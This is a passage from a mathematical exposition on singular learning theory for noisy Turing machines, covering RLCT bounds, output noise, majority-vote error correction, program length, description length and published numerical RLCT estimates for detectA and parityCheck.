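The argument for the codimension bound assumed that the first derivatives of K vanish at a solution. This is true in the interior of the parameter space, but at an edge a function can reach its minimum while its slope is nonzero. Clift and colleagues prove that, when the correct outputs are certain and there are finitely many inputs, every solution in the space of noisy codes lies at an edge, because at least one of its probabilities is zero.

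The noise-free calculation with BB was a case of this, and the needed parameter there cost log m instead of ½ log m. In the simplest form, the only needed parameter is the probability e of a wrong output, with a uniform prior. The loss K = −log(1 − e) has slope 1 at e = 0, and the averaged likelihood of n correct outputs is

∫₀¹ (1 − e)ⁿ de = 1/(n + 1).

so λ = 1. The prediction error agrees. After n correct outputs, the learner gives the next correct output a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so its expected loss is log[(n + 2)/(n + 1)], or about 1/n.

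Output noise removes the slope. Let the true label be wrong with probability μ/2. The model's label is then wrong with probability μ/2 + (1 − μ)e, and for e much smaller than μ the KL divergence is approximately

K ≈ 2(1 − μ)²e² / [μ(2 − μ)].

The loss is now quadratic, and λ = 1/2. The formulas give no negative probabilities when e is slightly negative, so K is still a KL divergence just beyond the edge. K therefore has an ordinary minimum at e = 0, and the argument for the codimension bound works again.

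The noise has to be in both the truth and the model. If only the model were noisy, no code could match the truth, so K would never reach zero. Murfet and Troiani credit Waring with the idea of adding it to both.

Clift and colleagues, who use no output noise, argue that the slope of K vanishes at every solution because K is never negative, and they apply the codimension bound to obtain λ ≤ 8 for detectA. The example with e shows that the first step fails at an edge. The one-step machine shows that the bound can fail too, by a calculation that is not in the papers. With A and B equally likely and no output noise,

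K = −½ log(1 − a) − ½ log(1 − b).

The solutions are the codes with a = b = 0, which have codimension 2, so the bound would give λ ≤ 1. But the average of exp(−nK) over the prior is

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (1 − a)^(n/2) (1 − b)^(n/2) da db = 1/(n/2 + 1)²,

which shrinks like n⁻². The RLCT is therefore 2.

The factor of two holds for every problem of this kind. Let eₓ(w) be the probability of a wrong output on input x, and let S(w) = Σₓ q(x)eₓ(w) be its average over the inputs. Near a solution, the loss without noise equals S up to constant factors, and the loss with noise equals Σₓ q(x)eₓ(w)² up to constant factors. None of the eₓ is negative, so

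S² ≤ Σₓ q(x)eₓ² ≤ S²/q_min,

where q_min is the probability of the rarest input that can occur. The loss with noise therefore behaves like the square of the loss without it. A squared quantity is below t when the quantity itself is below √t, so the volume that shrinks like t^λ without noise shrinks like t^(λ/2) with noise. Removing the output noise exactly doubles the RLCT.

The correct bound for a noise-free model is therefore c instead of c/2. For detectA, the bound is 16 with 14 free dimensions, 12 with 18 free dimensions and 10 with 20 free dimensions. The published bound of 8 is valid once output noise is added, but the argument does not establish it for Clift and colleagues' noise-free model. Waring compares Clift and colleagues' numerical estimates with his own bound of 6, which assumes output noise. If the experiments used the noise-free model as defined, the corresponding bound is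 12.

Edges can still affect the RLCT when there is output noise. Waring computes the RLCT of |x³ + y| with and without edges. When x and y can have either sign, the function is zero along a curve through the origin, and its RLCT is 1. When neither can be negative, the function is zero only at the origin. The region where it is below t then has area ¾t^(4/3), so the RLCT rises to 4/3. Output noise in effect squares an error probability. Squaring the function here halves both RLCTs, so they still differ, at 1/2 without the edges and 2/3 with them.

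The amount of noise does not affect λ, but it determines how many examples are necessary before λ describes the penalty. The following estimate is also not in the papers. For one needed parameter e and a small μ, the quadratic formula gives K ≈ e²/μ. The averaged likelihood is then about ½√(πμ/n), and the penalty is about

½ log n + ½ log(1/μ) + 0.12.

This applies only when n is well above 1/μ. With fewer examples, the data almost never contain a wrong label, the likelihood is close to (1 − e)ⁿ, and the penalty is close to log n, as it is without noise. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be too small to ever detect in experiments. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and 200 examples, the penalty for the needed parameter is about 5.3 nats, while ½ log n is 2.6. The coefficient of 1/2 appears only with more than a million examples.

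## Can a parameter that is used count for less than one?

With output noise, a parameter that must keep a particular value adds at most 1/2 to the RLCT. It adds less if the loss rises more slowly than the square of the parameter's distance from that value, which can happen when the program corrects errors as it runs. The values below assume output noise unless otherwise stated.

### Majority voting

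Suppose a program's output depends on one component of its transition table, and each read of that component is wrong with probability e. If the machine reads it once, the output is wrong with probability e. The loss then behaves like e², and λ = 1/2. Now suppose the machine reads it three times and acts on the majority. The output is wrong if two or three of the reads are wrong, which has probability

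3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

For e = 0.01 this probability is about 0.0003. The loss scales as its square, so it is of order e⁴ and λ = 1/4. The effective parameter count 2λ is therefore 1/2, even though the program uses the parameter on every run.

In a noise-free calculation that is not in the papers, with a uniform prior and 100 correct outputs, the posterior mean of e is about 0.010 for the single read and about 0.033 for the vote. The data constrain e less tightly under the vote because a small error in e rarely changes the output. The penalty in the free energy falls from 4.6 nats to 3.0.

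Voting helps here only because each read of a noisy code is a new random draw. If the code were drawn once per run, all three reads would agree, and the output would again be wrong with probability e.

Taking a majority vote among three components that each have their own parameter does not help either. If their error probabilities are a, b and c, the majority is wrong with probability about ab + bc + ca. This stays below a small number s mainly when all three are below about √s, a region whose volume is proportional to s^(3/2). The loss is the square of the error probability, so a loss below t corresponds to s = √t. The volume is then proportional to t^(3/4), which gives λ = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a single component without a vote.

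### The argument in "Simple versus Short"

Murfet's blog post *Simple versus Short* generalises the case of repeated reads. It varies one symbol of a program's code, so that each read is wrong with probability e, and supposes that the universal machine reads the symbol l times on every input. A particular sequence of reads with r errors then has probability

(1 − e)^(l−r) eʳ.

In the post, a program is robust to s errors if its output is correct whenever r is at most s. A wrong output then requires at least s + 1 errors, so its probability is at most a constant times e^(s+1).

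To find the order of the loss, the post expands the squared error in powers of e. The coefficient of eᵗ is a sum of products AⱼAₜ₋ⱼ for j from 1 to t − 1, where Aⱼ is the j-th derivative of an output's probability at e = 0. Robustness to s errors makes Aⱼ zero for every j up to s. If t is at most s + 1, the first factor in every product is zero, so the expansion starts at e^(s+2) or later. The post concludes that λ ≤ 1/(s + 2).

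That bound is correct, but it can be improved, because the proof uses only one of the two factors. A product can be nonzero only if j and t − j are both at least s + 1, which requires t to be at least 2s + 2. Therefore

λ ≤ 1/(2s + 2).

A majority vote over 2s + 1 reads attains this value, since s + 1 errors are enough to overturn it.

| Reads in the vote | Errors corrected (s) | Probability of a wrong output, for small e | Bound in the post | Actual λ | Counts as |
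|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | e | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3e² | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10e³ | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 3 | 35e⁴ | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Murfet and Troiani arrive at the sharper exponent in a more general setting. They choose a set of parameters, fix all the others at their definite values, and suppose that the machine gives the right output despite any C read errors within the set. If the set has d_J parameters, the RLCT of this restricted model is at most

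d_J / (2(C + 1)).

For a single parameter, this is 1/(2s + 2).

Their example is detectA, run for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of its 30 parameters, a single read error never changes the verdict, so the bound for those 24 is 24/4 = 6. Two errors together can change the verdict. On the string A, one error can make the machine write a B over the A, and another can make the entry for (accept, B) lead back to reject. For these two parameters alone, the loss behaves like a²b², so λ = 1/2, as the formula predicts, and the two together count as one parameter.

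The bound is far from tight for the full set of 24 parameters. Fixing the next states for (accept, blank) and (accept, B) as well leaves the other 22 parameters free, by the same reasoning as for Waring's table, so the codimension bound for the 24 parameters is 1.

### A read that no program can protect

An earlier version of Murfet and Troiani's paper stated the error-correction bound for all d parameters at once. The revision restricts it to a chosen set, because no machine in this model can correct every single error. The machine's output is its state at the end of the run, which comes from one last read of a next-state component. If that read is wrong, the output is wrong, even if the machine used voting to correct earlier errors.

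This also gives a lower bound on λ, by an argument that is not in the papers. Take one string that the machine should accept and one that it should reject. Their last steps must use different entries, since one entry leads to accept and the other to reject. Each of these entries has M − 1 wrong next states, whose probabilities must all be zero. Near a solution, the probability of a wrong verdict is at least a constant times the sum of those M − 1 probabilities. Squaring that sum gives an RLCT of (M − 1)/2 for each entry, so

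λ ≥ M − 1

for any problem in which both verdicts occur. The bound is 1 for detectA, which the one-step version attains exactly, and 5 for parityCheck. Without output noise, both figures double. Error correction can reduce what other parameters cost, but not these.

### The shift machine

Waring works out a small case of fractional counting exactly, using the Shift Machine, whose counter sets how far a string moves to the left. Here the transition table is certain, and the two parameters describe uncertain squares on the initial tape. The counter is 2 with probability h and otherwise 0. The first letter of the string is B with probability b and otherwise A (the thesis uses k = 1 − b). The second letter is always A, and the third is known but varies from one input to another. After the machine runs for two steps, the observer looks at the square to the right of the head, which should hold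 an A.

With the counter at 0, the machine halts immediately and the observer sees the first letter. With the counter at 2, the head moves right twice and the observer sees the third letter. If read errors make the head move only once, the observer sees the second letter, which is the desired A.

Suppose that the third letter is A in some examples and B in others. The only solution is then h = 0 and b = 0, a counter of 0 followed by an A. When the third letter is B, the probability of a wrong output is

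(1 − h)(1 − h²)b + h³.

The cube appears because the head moves twice only if three separate draws all give a counter of 2. One draw decides the first move, and the second move needs two more because the model works out the symbol under the head and the current state independently. As long as the first letter is right, the machine corrects one or two errors in the counter without any deliberate voting.

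Near the solution, the loss behaves like b² + h⁶, and the sum rule gives

λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

The first letter counts as one parameter and the counter as one third, for a total of 4/3. If the loss were exactly b² + h⁶, a tolerance of one millionth would allow b up to 0.001 and h up to 0.1. Waring describes a model as more weakly coupled to a parameter like h.

In a second version of the problem, the third letter is always A. An output can then be wrong only if the head never moves and the first letter is B, which has probability

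(1 − h)(1 − h²)b.

This is zero whenever h = 1 or b = 0, so there are now many solutions. The thesis rewrites the part that depends on h as (1 + h)(1 − h)³ and obtains λ = 1/6. That is a slip. Since 1 − h² = (1 − h)(1 + h), the correct factorisation is

(1 − h)(1 − h²) = (1 + h)(1 − h)².

The loss therefore behaves like (1 − h)⁴b². The first factor has an RLCT of 1/4 and the second has 1/2. The RLCT of the product is the smaller of the two, so λ = 1/4.

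As h goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the product (1 − h)(1 − h²) falls from 0.019 to 0.000199, a factor of about 95. This confirms the exponent of 2, since a square would give a factor of roughly 100 and a cube roughly 1,000. Counting errors gives the same answer. When the true counter is 2, two misreadings, one at each step, are enough to keep the head where it started. The machine therefore corrects only one error, so s = 1 and 1/(2s + 2) = 1/4. In the version of the shift machine that Clift and colleagues analyse, the factor 1 − h also appears only as a square.

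Waring's qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction, because the posterior still concentrates near h = 1 rather than near b = 0, where the local RLCT is 1/2. But the odds in favour of h = 1 grow in proportion to n^(1/4) rather than n^(1/3). With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 10 instead of about 22, ignoring constants.

### Does error correction pay for itself?

*Simple versus Short* draws a broader conclusion from its bound. If two programs have the same length and predict equally well, the posterior should, other things being equal, give more probability to the one that corrects its errors. Watanabe's free energy formula supports this whenever error correction lowers the local RLCT. Other things are hard to keep equal, though, because a program that votes needs extra instructions to do so, and the machine can misread those too.

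A rough calculation, again not from the papers, shows how much room there is. Suppose a program has c needed parameters, each with its own squared term in the loss. Voting protects all of them against one error but requires v further parameters that nothing protects. The RLCT changes from c/2 to

c/4 + v/2,

which is an improvement only if v is less than c/2. If the vote corrects s errors instead of one, the condition becomes v < cs/(s + 1). However many reads the machine takes, the voting mechanism must need fewer parameters than it protects.

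The condition is harder to meet with small data sets. In the noise-free example with 100 correct outputs, voting lowers the total by about 1.7 nats for each parameter it protects, and each additional unprotected parameter adds 4.6 nats. So even a mechanism with a single needed parameter would have to protect at least three others.

detectA is probably too small to benefit. The solutions found earlier leave at most ten needed parameters, so correcting one error in each would save at most 10/4 = 2.5. An additional entry in a table of that size has five parameters, and if all of them are needed, it adds 2.5 and cancels the saving. One entry would not be enough for a vote anyway. The machine would have to return to the start of the string, count its passes and remember the earlier verdicts, which takes more states, and every new state adds a parameter to each existing entry. Three passes over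 a ten-letter string would also take more than thirty steps, where the original needs ten. A large program has better prospects. The machine can run the same entries three times without storing three copies of them, so the voting mechanism need not grow in proportion to the program.

In the revised paper, Murfet and Troiani say only that simple majority voting may be useful when the correction mechanism is itself protected, and that allowing errors in the mechanism is a further problem. How to compute reliably with unreliable parts is a much older question than singular learning theory. John von Neumann showed that a machine can keep local errors under control by carrying out each step several times and taking a majority vote, and Ilir Çapuni and Péter Gács later constructed Turing machines that withstand certain kinds of faults. These results concern whether the output is correct and don't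 settle whether the RLCT goes down once every parameter of the correcting machine is free to vary. Neither Murfet's post nor his paper with Troiani gives an example in which it does.

### Gradient training

All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior, but most learned programs come from gradient descent, which Clift and colleagues treat as a different process from sampling the posterior. *Simple versus Short* states that nobody knows whether neural network training favors run-time error correction. It suggests a possible example in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where "backup heads" take over a task when researchers disable the component that normally performs it.

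A reader commenting under *Simple versus Short* concludes that training selects programs that are robust to errors in their inputs, but admits to lacking the mathematics to evaluate the argument properly. The post does not establish this conclusion, because its result is about the posterior rather than training, and about errors in reading the program when the input is known exactly.

There is also reason to doubt that the mechanism carries over directly to networks, because a weight normally has the same value every time the network uses it, so repeated use does not average out an error in it. Redundancy between different weights is closer to the vote among three separate components, which raised λ from 1/2 to 3/4. A backup that works whenever the main component fails does better, because its loss behaves like a²b², which leaves λ at 1/2 and gains only the log log n term that comes with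 a higher multiplicity.

Even in the noisy Turing machine, gradient descent treats a protected parameter differently from an unprotected one. At e = 0.01, the slope of the error probability is 1 for a single read, about 3 if the machine reads the component three times and any error is fatal, and about 0.06 if it takes a majority vote. Clift and Murfet's observation that gradient descent adjusts frequently used components sooner therefore fails near a solution when the repeated reads correct one another. The small slope shows that gradient descent is slow to remove the remaining error, but not that it is more likely to find a program that votes.

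## How is the RLCT related to the length of a program?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Waring compares the first N digits of π with N random digits. A short program can calculate the digits of π from the series π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, however large N is, but a program for the random digits has to list them all. Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant.

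In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to formalise Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. In Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian learner gives every program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If two programs fit the data equally well, the learner favours the shorter one. No computer can carry out this procedure in full.

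### Short programs under a uniform prior

A prior can favour short programs even if it isn't defined in terms of program length. Lucius Bushnaq's post *From SLT to AIT* (2025) links singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, starting from a uniform prior over all strings of L bits. If a program needs only the first ℓ bits, the remaining L − ℓ "garbage bits" can take any value. The program therefore appears in 2^(L−ℓ) of the 2^L strings, a share of 2^(−ℓ), which is Solomonoff's weight.

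Unread entries in a transition table correspond to garbage bits. A table with 10 states and 5 symbols has 50 entries, and each can hold any of 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 combinations. Suppose one solution reads 6 entries and another reads 12. The first leaves 44 entries free and the second leaves 38, so 150⁶ (about 11 trillion) times as many tables contain the first. This is a direct count, not a published figure. Each entry that a program reads adds log₂ 150, or about 7.2 bits, to its length.

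For ordinary tables, these odds don't depend on the number of examples, because both programs fit all of them. For noisy codes, the odds change with the amount of data if the local RLCTs differ.

### The length theorem

Clift and colleagues measure the length of a machine with M′ states and N′ symbols by the number of entries in its own table, M′N′. For a given problem, c is the smallest value of M′N′ among the machines that solve it. They call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem, although it counts entries rather than bits. They argue that if the problem is to print a fixed string from a blank tape, with ample time, c agrees with the string's usual Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant factor.

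Their theorem concerns a space of noisy codes with M states and N symbols, which may be more than the shortest solution needs:

λ ≤ (M + N)c / 2.

To prove it, we copy the entries of a machine that attains the minimum c into the larger table and keep them fixed. The machine starts in one of its own states, with only its own symbols on the tape. Its entries lead only to those states and write only those symbols, so it never uses the rest of the table. The other entries can therefore contain any distributions without changing the outputs. Only the M + N parameters in each of the c copied entries are fixed, so this family of solutions has codimension (M + N)c, and the codimension bound gives the theorem.

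Waring gives the same proof for a model with output noise. Without output noise, the codimension bound is twice as large, so the bound in the theorem becomes (M + N)c.

Since d = NM(N + M), the theorem's bound equals the regular value d/2 multiplied by c/(NM), the share of the table that the shortest solution occupies. detectA needs three symbols and both verdict states, so c = 6 and the program fills its whole table. The bound is then 15, the same as d/2. In a table with 10 states and 5 symbols, d is 750 and a regular model would have λ = 375, but the shortest solution still has six entries, so the bound is 45.

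The theorem gives such a weak result for the small table because it counts whole entries, and all six belong to the shortest machine. Counting components gave the earlier bound of 5 because 20 of the 30 parameters in those entries are free.

### Unused states and symbols

The bound for detectA rises from 15 to 45 in the larger table, although the program is the same, because each of its six entries now has 15 parameters instead of 5. The new parameters are the probabilities of writing either of two unused symbols and of entering any of eight unused states. The proof fixes them at zero, for the same reason as for the unused third state.

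Another version of detectA shows that unused symbols need not raise the RLCT at all. (This calculation and the table below are not in the papers.) Let the machine move right at every step, in both states. It never returns to a square, so it doesn't matter what it writes there. In each of the six entries, only the next state and the move have to keep their values, which takes (M − 1) + 2 = M + 1 parameters. The codimension is 6(M + 1), so

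λ ≤ 3(M + 1),

and the number of symbols has dropped out.

Unused states raise the RLCT. The earlier lower bound λ ≥ M − 1 comes from the last read of the run, and each additional state adds one more wrong state in which the run could end.

| States (M) | Symbols (N) | Regular value d/2 | Length theorem | Bound from always moving right | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
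| 10 | 5 | 375 | 45 | 33 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 55,000 | 330 | 33 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 26,250 | 315 | 303 | 99 |

The shortest solution has six entries in every row, but the RLCT is at most 5 in the smallest table and at least 99 in the table with a hundred states. The length of the shortest solution therefore does not determine the RLCT.

### Programs of equal length

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the RLCT, so it does not show that a longer program has a higher RLCT. This matters for an argument about learning that Clift and colleagues sketch, which uses program length as the penalty when comparing the free energies of a short program that makes some errors and a long, accurate one. The long program's actual penalty may be much smaller than its length suggests, for instance if the program corrects its own read errors.

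The RLCT can also differ between two programs of the same length. In the shift machine problem where the third letter is always A, one solution is a counter of 0 followed by an A, and another is a counter of 2 followed by a B. Both are two squares long and give the same output on every allowed input, but their local RLCTs are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, so the posterior increasingly favours the second.

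Murfet and Troiani's general conclusion, which they call structural Bayesianism, is that the posterior can give more weight to one way of computing a function than to another, because the loss around a program depends on how errors in its parts affect the output. Zach Furman argues in an online comment that, for learning in general, two programs for the same function lie at different points of the loss landscape, with different gradients around them, so the learning process can treat them differently. This is a reason to study programs as well as functions, but we cannot infer from it which programs a given training method will favour.

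Some differences between tables have little effect on the geometry. The two printed tables for detectA belong to the same 20-dimensional family, so a straight line of perfect codes joins them. Murfet and Troiani also compare the two tables when only the next state on reading an A in state reject can vary. For a two-step run on six equally likely strings, both tables have a restricted RLCT of 1/2 and a second-order term of w²/6 in the squared error, where w is the probability of the wrong next state.

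Other features of a program do show up in the second derivatives. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate entries, so that an error in the entries for one kind never affects an input of the other. Murfet and Troiani show that the mixed second derivative for two components is proportional to the average, over inputs, of the number of single read errors in one component that spoil the output times the corresponding number for the other. If the two components handle different kinds of input, one of these numbers is zero for every input, so the mixed derivative is zero. The mixed derivatives therefore reflect how the program splits its inputs between entries, but a difference in them need not change the RLCT. For example, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² have different mixed derivatives, but both have λ = 1.

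### Description length as a volume

Minimum description length is a method of choosing between models by treating learning as data compression. In a two-part code, a sender first describes a distribution and then sends the data in a code based on it, where an outcome of probability p takes −log p nats. A more precise description lengthens the first part and shortens the second. The redundancy of the code is how much longer it is than the code of a sender who knows the true distribution.

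*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to singular models. It proves that a two-part code exists whose redundancy has the same terms that grow with n as the penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, such that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence ε of some grid point. Each grid point gets a codeword of length log(1/V(ε)), where V(ε) is the share of the parameter space whose distributions lie within ε of that point. Distributions that many parameter values produce therefore have short descriptions.

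The best choice of ε is about 1/n. A much coarser grid would make the code for the data too long, and a much finer one would use bits on differences too small to detect with n examples. Since V(1/n) shrinks like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), its negative logarithm gives both terms, λ log n and −(m−1) log log n. The proof assumes independent examples, a true distribution that the model contains, and a positive lower bound on all probabilities. For learned Turing machines with finitely many inputs, output noise provides the lower bound.

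Program length under a uniform prior is also the negative logarithm of a share, but for ordinary tables the share doesn't depend on the amount of data. In the one-step version of detectA, a quarter of all tables work, so it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify that a table works. With a noisy code, λ = 1, and at n = 1,000 the description takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, ignoring constants, because the sender has to give two error probabilities to within about 1/√n, and each takes about five bits. These figures are separate calculations based on the earlier counts.

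Kolmogorov complexity is a length, while the RLCT is a rate at which a length grows. When m = 1, each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to the description, which is at most five bits for detectA in its own table.

### Bounds on the total prediction error

Bushnaq uses program length to bound a learner's total prediction error. The learner predicts binary labels from inputs, starting from a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length. An unknown program generates the labels, and the shortest program equivalent to it has K bits, where K is at most the fixed length. Programs equivalent to the true one have a combined prior probability of at least 2^(−K). The learner's averaged prediction therefore gives any sequence of labels at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected total loss exceeds the true program's by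 at most K bits, however many examples there are.

The same argument works for ordinary transition tables. By the earlier count, at least one table in 432 solves detectA. A learner with a uniform prior over these tables therefore has a total loss of at most log₂ 432, or about 8.75 bits. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct verdict a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most eight times.

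This limit does not depend on where the inputs come from. They could all be single letters for a long time and then all be ten-letter strings, and the total would still be at most 8.75 bits. By contrast, Watanabe's result that the expected error is about λ/n applies to new examples from the same distribution as the data. It also assumes that n is large, which Bushnaq's bound does not.

A practical learner has limited time and memory, and the program that generated the labels may need more of both than the learner has. Bushnaq therefore compares the learner with any program p* that runs within those limits. The learner's total loss exceeds that of p* by at most the length of p*. This bound is useful only if some short, fast program predicts well. Bushnaq observes that such programs seem to exist for many real problems, but does not explain why.

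For a neural network, the prior is uniform over a bounded region of parameter space, and no single parameter has positive probability. Bushnaq instead considers all parameters that give nearly the same predictions as some reference parameter w*. Their log-probabilities must agree with those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. If these parameters make up a share S(ε) of the space, then after n examples

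(learner's total loss) ≤ (total loss of w*) + nε + log₂(1/S(ε)).

The proof is the same as for programs, except that each example may take an extra ε bits. Like the earlier bounds, this one does not require independent inputs or a large n.

The drawback is that the parameters have to agree on every possible input, whereas the RLCT requires a small loss only on average. The one-step version of detectA shows how much this can matter, though this comparison is not in the post. With output noise, a small error probability a changes the log-probability of a wrong label in proportion to a, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to a². Agreement to within ε therefore requires both error probabilities to be below a constant times ε, so S(ε) shrinks like ε². With ε = 1/n, the bound grows like 2 log₂ n bits. For independent examples, the learner's actual excess loss grows like λ log₂ n, which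 is half as much.

How closely learning with networks resembles learning with programs remains an open question. Bushnaq's first conjecture is that a learner that uses programs can do as well as one that uses a network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's architecture. This seems plausible because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second conjecture is that a network can do as well as the programs, apart from a penalty for describing the universal machine. Bushnaq expects this to fail for some architectures. A family of polynomials, for example, counts as a network under the post's definition but is unlikely to behave like a collection of programs. The conjecture might hold for recurrent networks or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq found it harder to prove than expected.

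One possible construction uses part of a transformer to simulate a universal machine and the remaining weights to store the program. If a short program leaves some of those weights unused, they are free, just as unread entries are free in the length theorem. This would give only an upper bound on the learning coefficient, since the network may be able to predict equally well with fewer effective parameters than it needs to run a simulated program. Murfet and Troiani expect the learning coefficient to be related to program length for many ways of making programs continuous, because unused parts of a program will often leave parameters free.

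### Changing the universal machine

A program written for one universal machine also runs on another if a simulator of the first machine is placed before it. Changing the machine therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the simulator, which is the same for every program. Bushnaq shows that this still holds when time and memory are limited, as long as the second machine has enough extra time and memory for the simulation. The simulator can be long compared with a small program, since a table for detectA takes only 6 × log₂ 18, or about 25 bits. But its length does not grow with the amount of data n, whereas the effect of a change in the RLCT λ does, because λ multiplies log n.

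An example that is not in the papers shows that the length of the shortest solution does not give a positive lower bound on the RLCT that holds for every universal machine. If the universal machine reads every component three times and acts on the majority, it runs each ordinary table exactly as before, so the shortest solution has the same length. But, as in the earlier majority vote, each needed parameter then contributes half as much to λ, so λ for the one-step version of detectA falls from 1 to 1/2. With 2s + 1 reads, λ is 1/(s + 1), which approaches zero as s grows. Because the universal machine's own instructions contain no noise, this vote protects even the last read of the run from errors, which no program can do.

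The value of λ also depends on the rule for handling uncertainty. In Waring's first version of the shift machine, λ is 2/3 because the counter misleads the observer only after three separate draws go wrong. If the machine instead drew the counter once and reused that value, one wrong draw would be enough. The loss would then behave like b² + h² and λ would be 1, though again no ordinary program would change.

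Murfet and Troiani discuss several choices of this kind. One is a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of carrying out the steps, so the structure of that part does not affect the geometry. Even with the universal machine fixed, there is more than one way to express its operation in linear logic, the formal system they use to keep track of repeated reads. The choice determines how read errors propagate through the calculation, so it may change the RLCT.

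Changing the time limit may affect the geometry even when two programs both halt on every allowed input well before it. This is because the geometry also depends on runs with read errors, some of which may never halt. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that the single fixed limit is a weakness of their approach.

Clift and colleagues think this dependence could be useful. A universal machine could have special states that trigger whole subroutines, so that its programs would be written in a higher-level language. A suitable choice might lower the RLCT of the solutions and make them easier to find. With n examples and solutions of RLCT λ, an imperfect code can have lower free energy than the solutions only if its excess loss is below about λ (log n)/n. For λ = 5 and 200 examples, this margin is about 0.13 nats, and halving λ would halve it. Clift and colleagues suggest that such imperfect codes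 may be one reason program synthesis often gets stuck, although their argument concerns the posterior, not gradient descent.

Murfet and Troiani respond that a program's internal structure depends on how a machine executes it, so we should expect different universal machines to give different geometries. They also argue that their way of making programs continuous lets us interpret every term in the expansion of the squared error around a program in terms of read errors, because the term's coefficient comes from counting the patterns of errors that make the output wrong. An arbitrary choice would generally lack this correspondence.

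This justifies comparing two programs on the same universal machine, under the same rule and time limit. The RLCT still depends on those choices as well as on the program, and Murfet and Troiani do not claim that their construction is the only natural one. Some features of the geometry might stay the same when the universal machine changes, as Kolmogorov complexity does up to a constant. But no theorem establishes this, and they consider it unclear what such a theorem could state.

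## What do estimates of the RLCT for learned Turing machines show?

The bounds so far come from reading transition tables by hand. We can also estimate an RLCT numerically by sampling noisy codes from the posterior and measuring how their loss varies. Clift and colleagues did this for detectA and parityCheck, and theirs appear to be the only published estimates for noisy Turing machines. Waring repeats their estimates and adds none, and the later paper by Murfet and Troiani is theoretical.

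### Reading the RLCT from a slope

The method comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012). It uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, before multiplying it by the prior. The temperature is T = 1/β. Tempering has roughly the same effect as replacing n examples with n/T, so at a higher temperature the posterior spreads to codes with larger losses. How fast the average loss rises with temperature depends on how much volume there is at each loss, which the RLCT measures.

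By the earlier calculation, with nβ in place of n, the negative logarithm of the prior average of exp(−nβK) is approximately λ log(nβ) plus a constant when m = 1. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average of nK(w) under the tempered posterior:

average of nK(w) ≈ λ/β = λT.

Watanabe proves a version of this for real data, with T proportional to log n. The average total loss is then the total loss of the best parameter, plus λT, plus a random term that grows like √T. The loss of the best parameter does not depend on T, so a plot of average loss against temperature is approximately a straight line with slope λ. The random term makes the estimate of λ converge slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/√log n, which falls by only 38% as n goes from 200 examples to a million.

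The method works well on some models whose RLCTs are known. Watanabe used 100 data sets of 500 examples to test it on reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose matrix of coefficients has limited rank. The largest version had 72 nominal parameters, so its RLCT would be 36 if the model were regular. The exact RLCT was 17, and the estimates averaged 16.53 with a standard deviation of 0.88.

Estimates from smaller samples are less precise. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) used a mixture of two normal distributions with an exact RLCT of 0.75. In 1,000 simulations with 200 examples each, the slope estimate from two well-separated temperatures averaged 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When the two temperatures were close together, the standard deviation rose to 0.89.

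Watanabe's theorem assumes that a best parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space, whereas the solutions of a noise-free Turing machine problem all lie at an edge. A simple case suggests that the slope can still work there. (This calculation and the others in this section that have no named source are not in the papers.) Take one needed parameter e with a uniform prior and a likelihood of (1 − e)ᴿ, where R is the number of times the data test it. The average total loss is exactly RT/(R + T), so the slope is

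(R/(R + T))².

This approaches the correct noise-free value, λ = 1, when R is much larger than T. With R = 200 and T = log 500 ≈ 6.2, it is 0.94.

### The experiments

Clift and colleagues sampled with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to move through the parameter space. For each data set they ran chains at five inverse temperatures centred on a chosen value and fitted a straight line to the average losses. They averaged the slopes over the data sets.

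| | detectA | parityCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal parameters | 30 | 240 |
| Examples in each data set | 200 | 100 |
| Data sets | 4 | 3 |
| Shortest string | 4 | 1 |
| Longest string | 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| Steps of the machine | 10 | 42 |
| Samples | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Burn-in steps | 1,000 | 500 |
| Central temperature | log 500 or log 1,000 | log 300 |

The results are as follows, with standard deviations in brackets.

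| Problem | Longest string | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 7 | 8.09 (3.52) | 6.53 (2.09) |
| detectA | 8 | 4.60 (1.16) | 4.43 (1.07) |
| detectA | 9 | 5.30 (2.42) | 4.03 (1.87) |
| detectA | 10 | 3.22 (1.17) | 3.43 (1.00) |
| parityCheck | 5 | 4.41 (0.25) | – |
| parityCheck | 6 | 4.01 (0.37) | – |
| parityCheck | 7 | 3.89 (0.28) | – |

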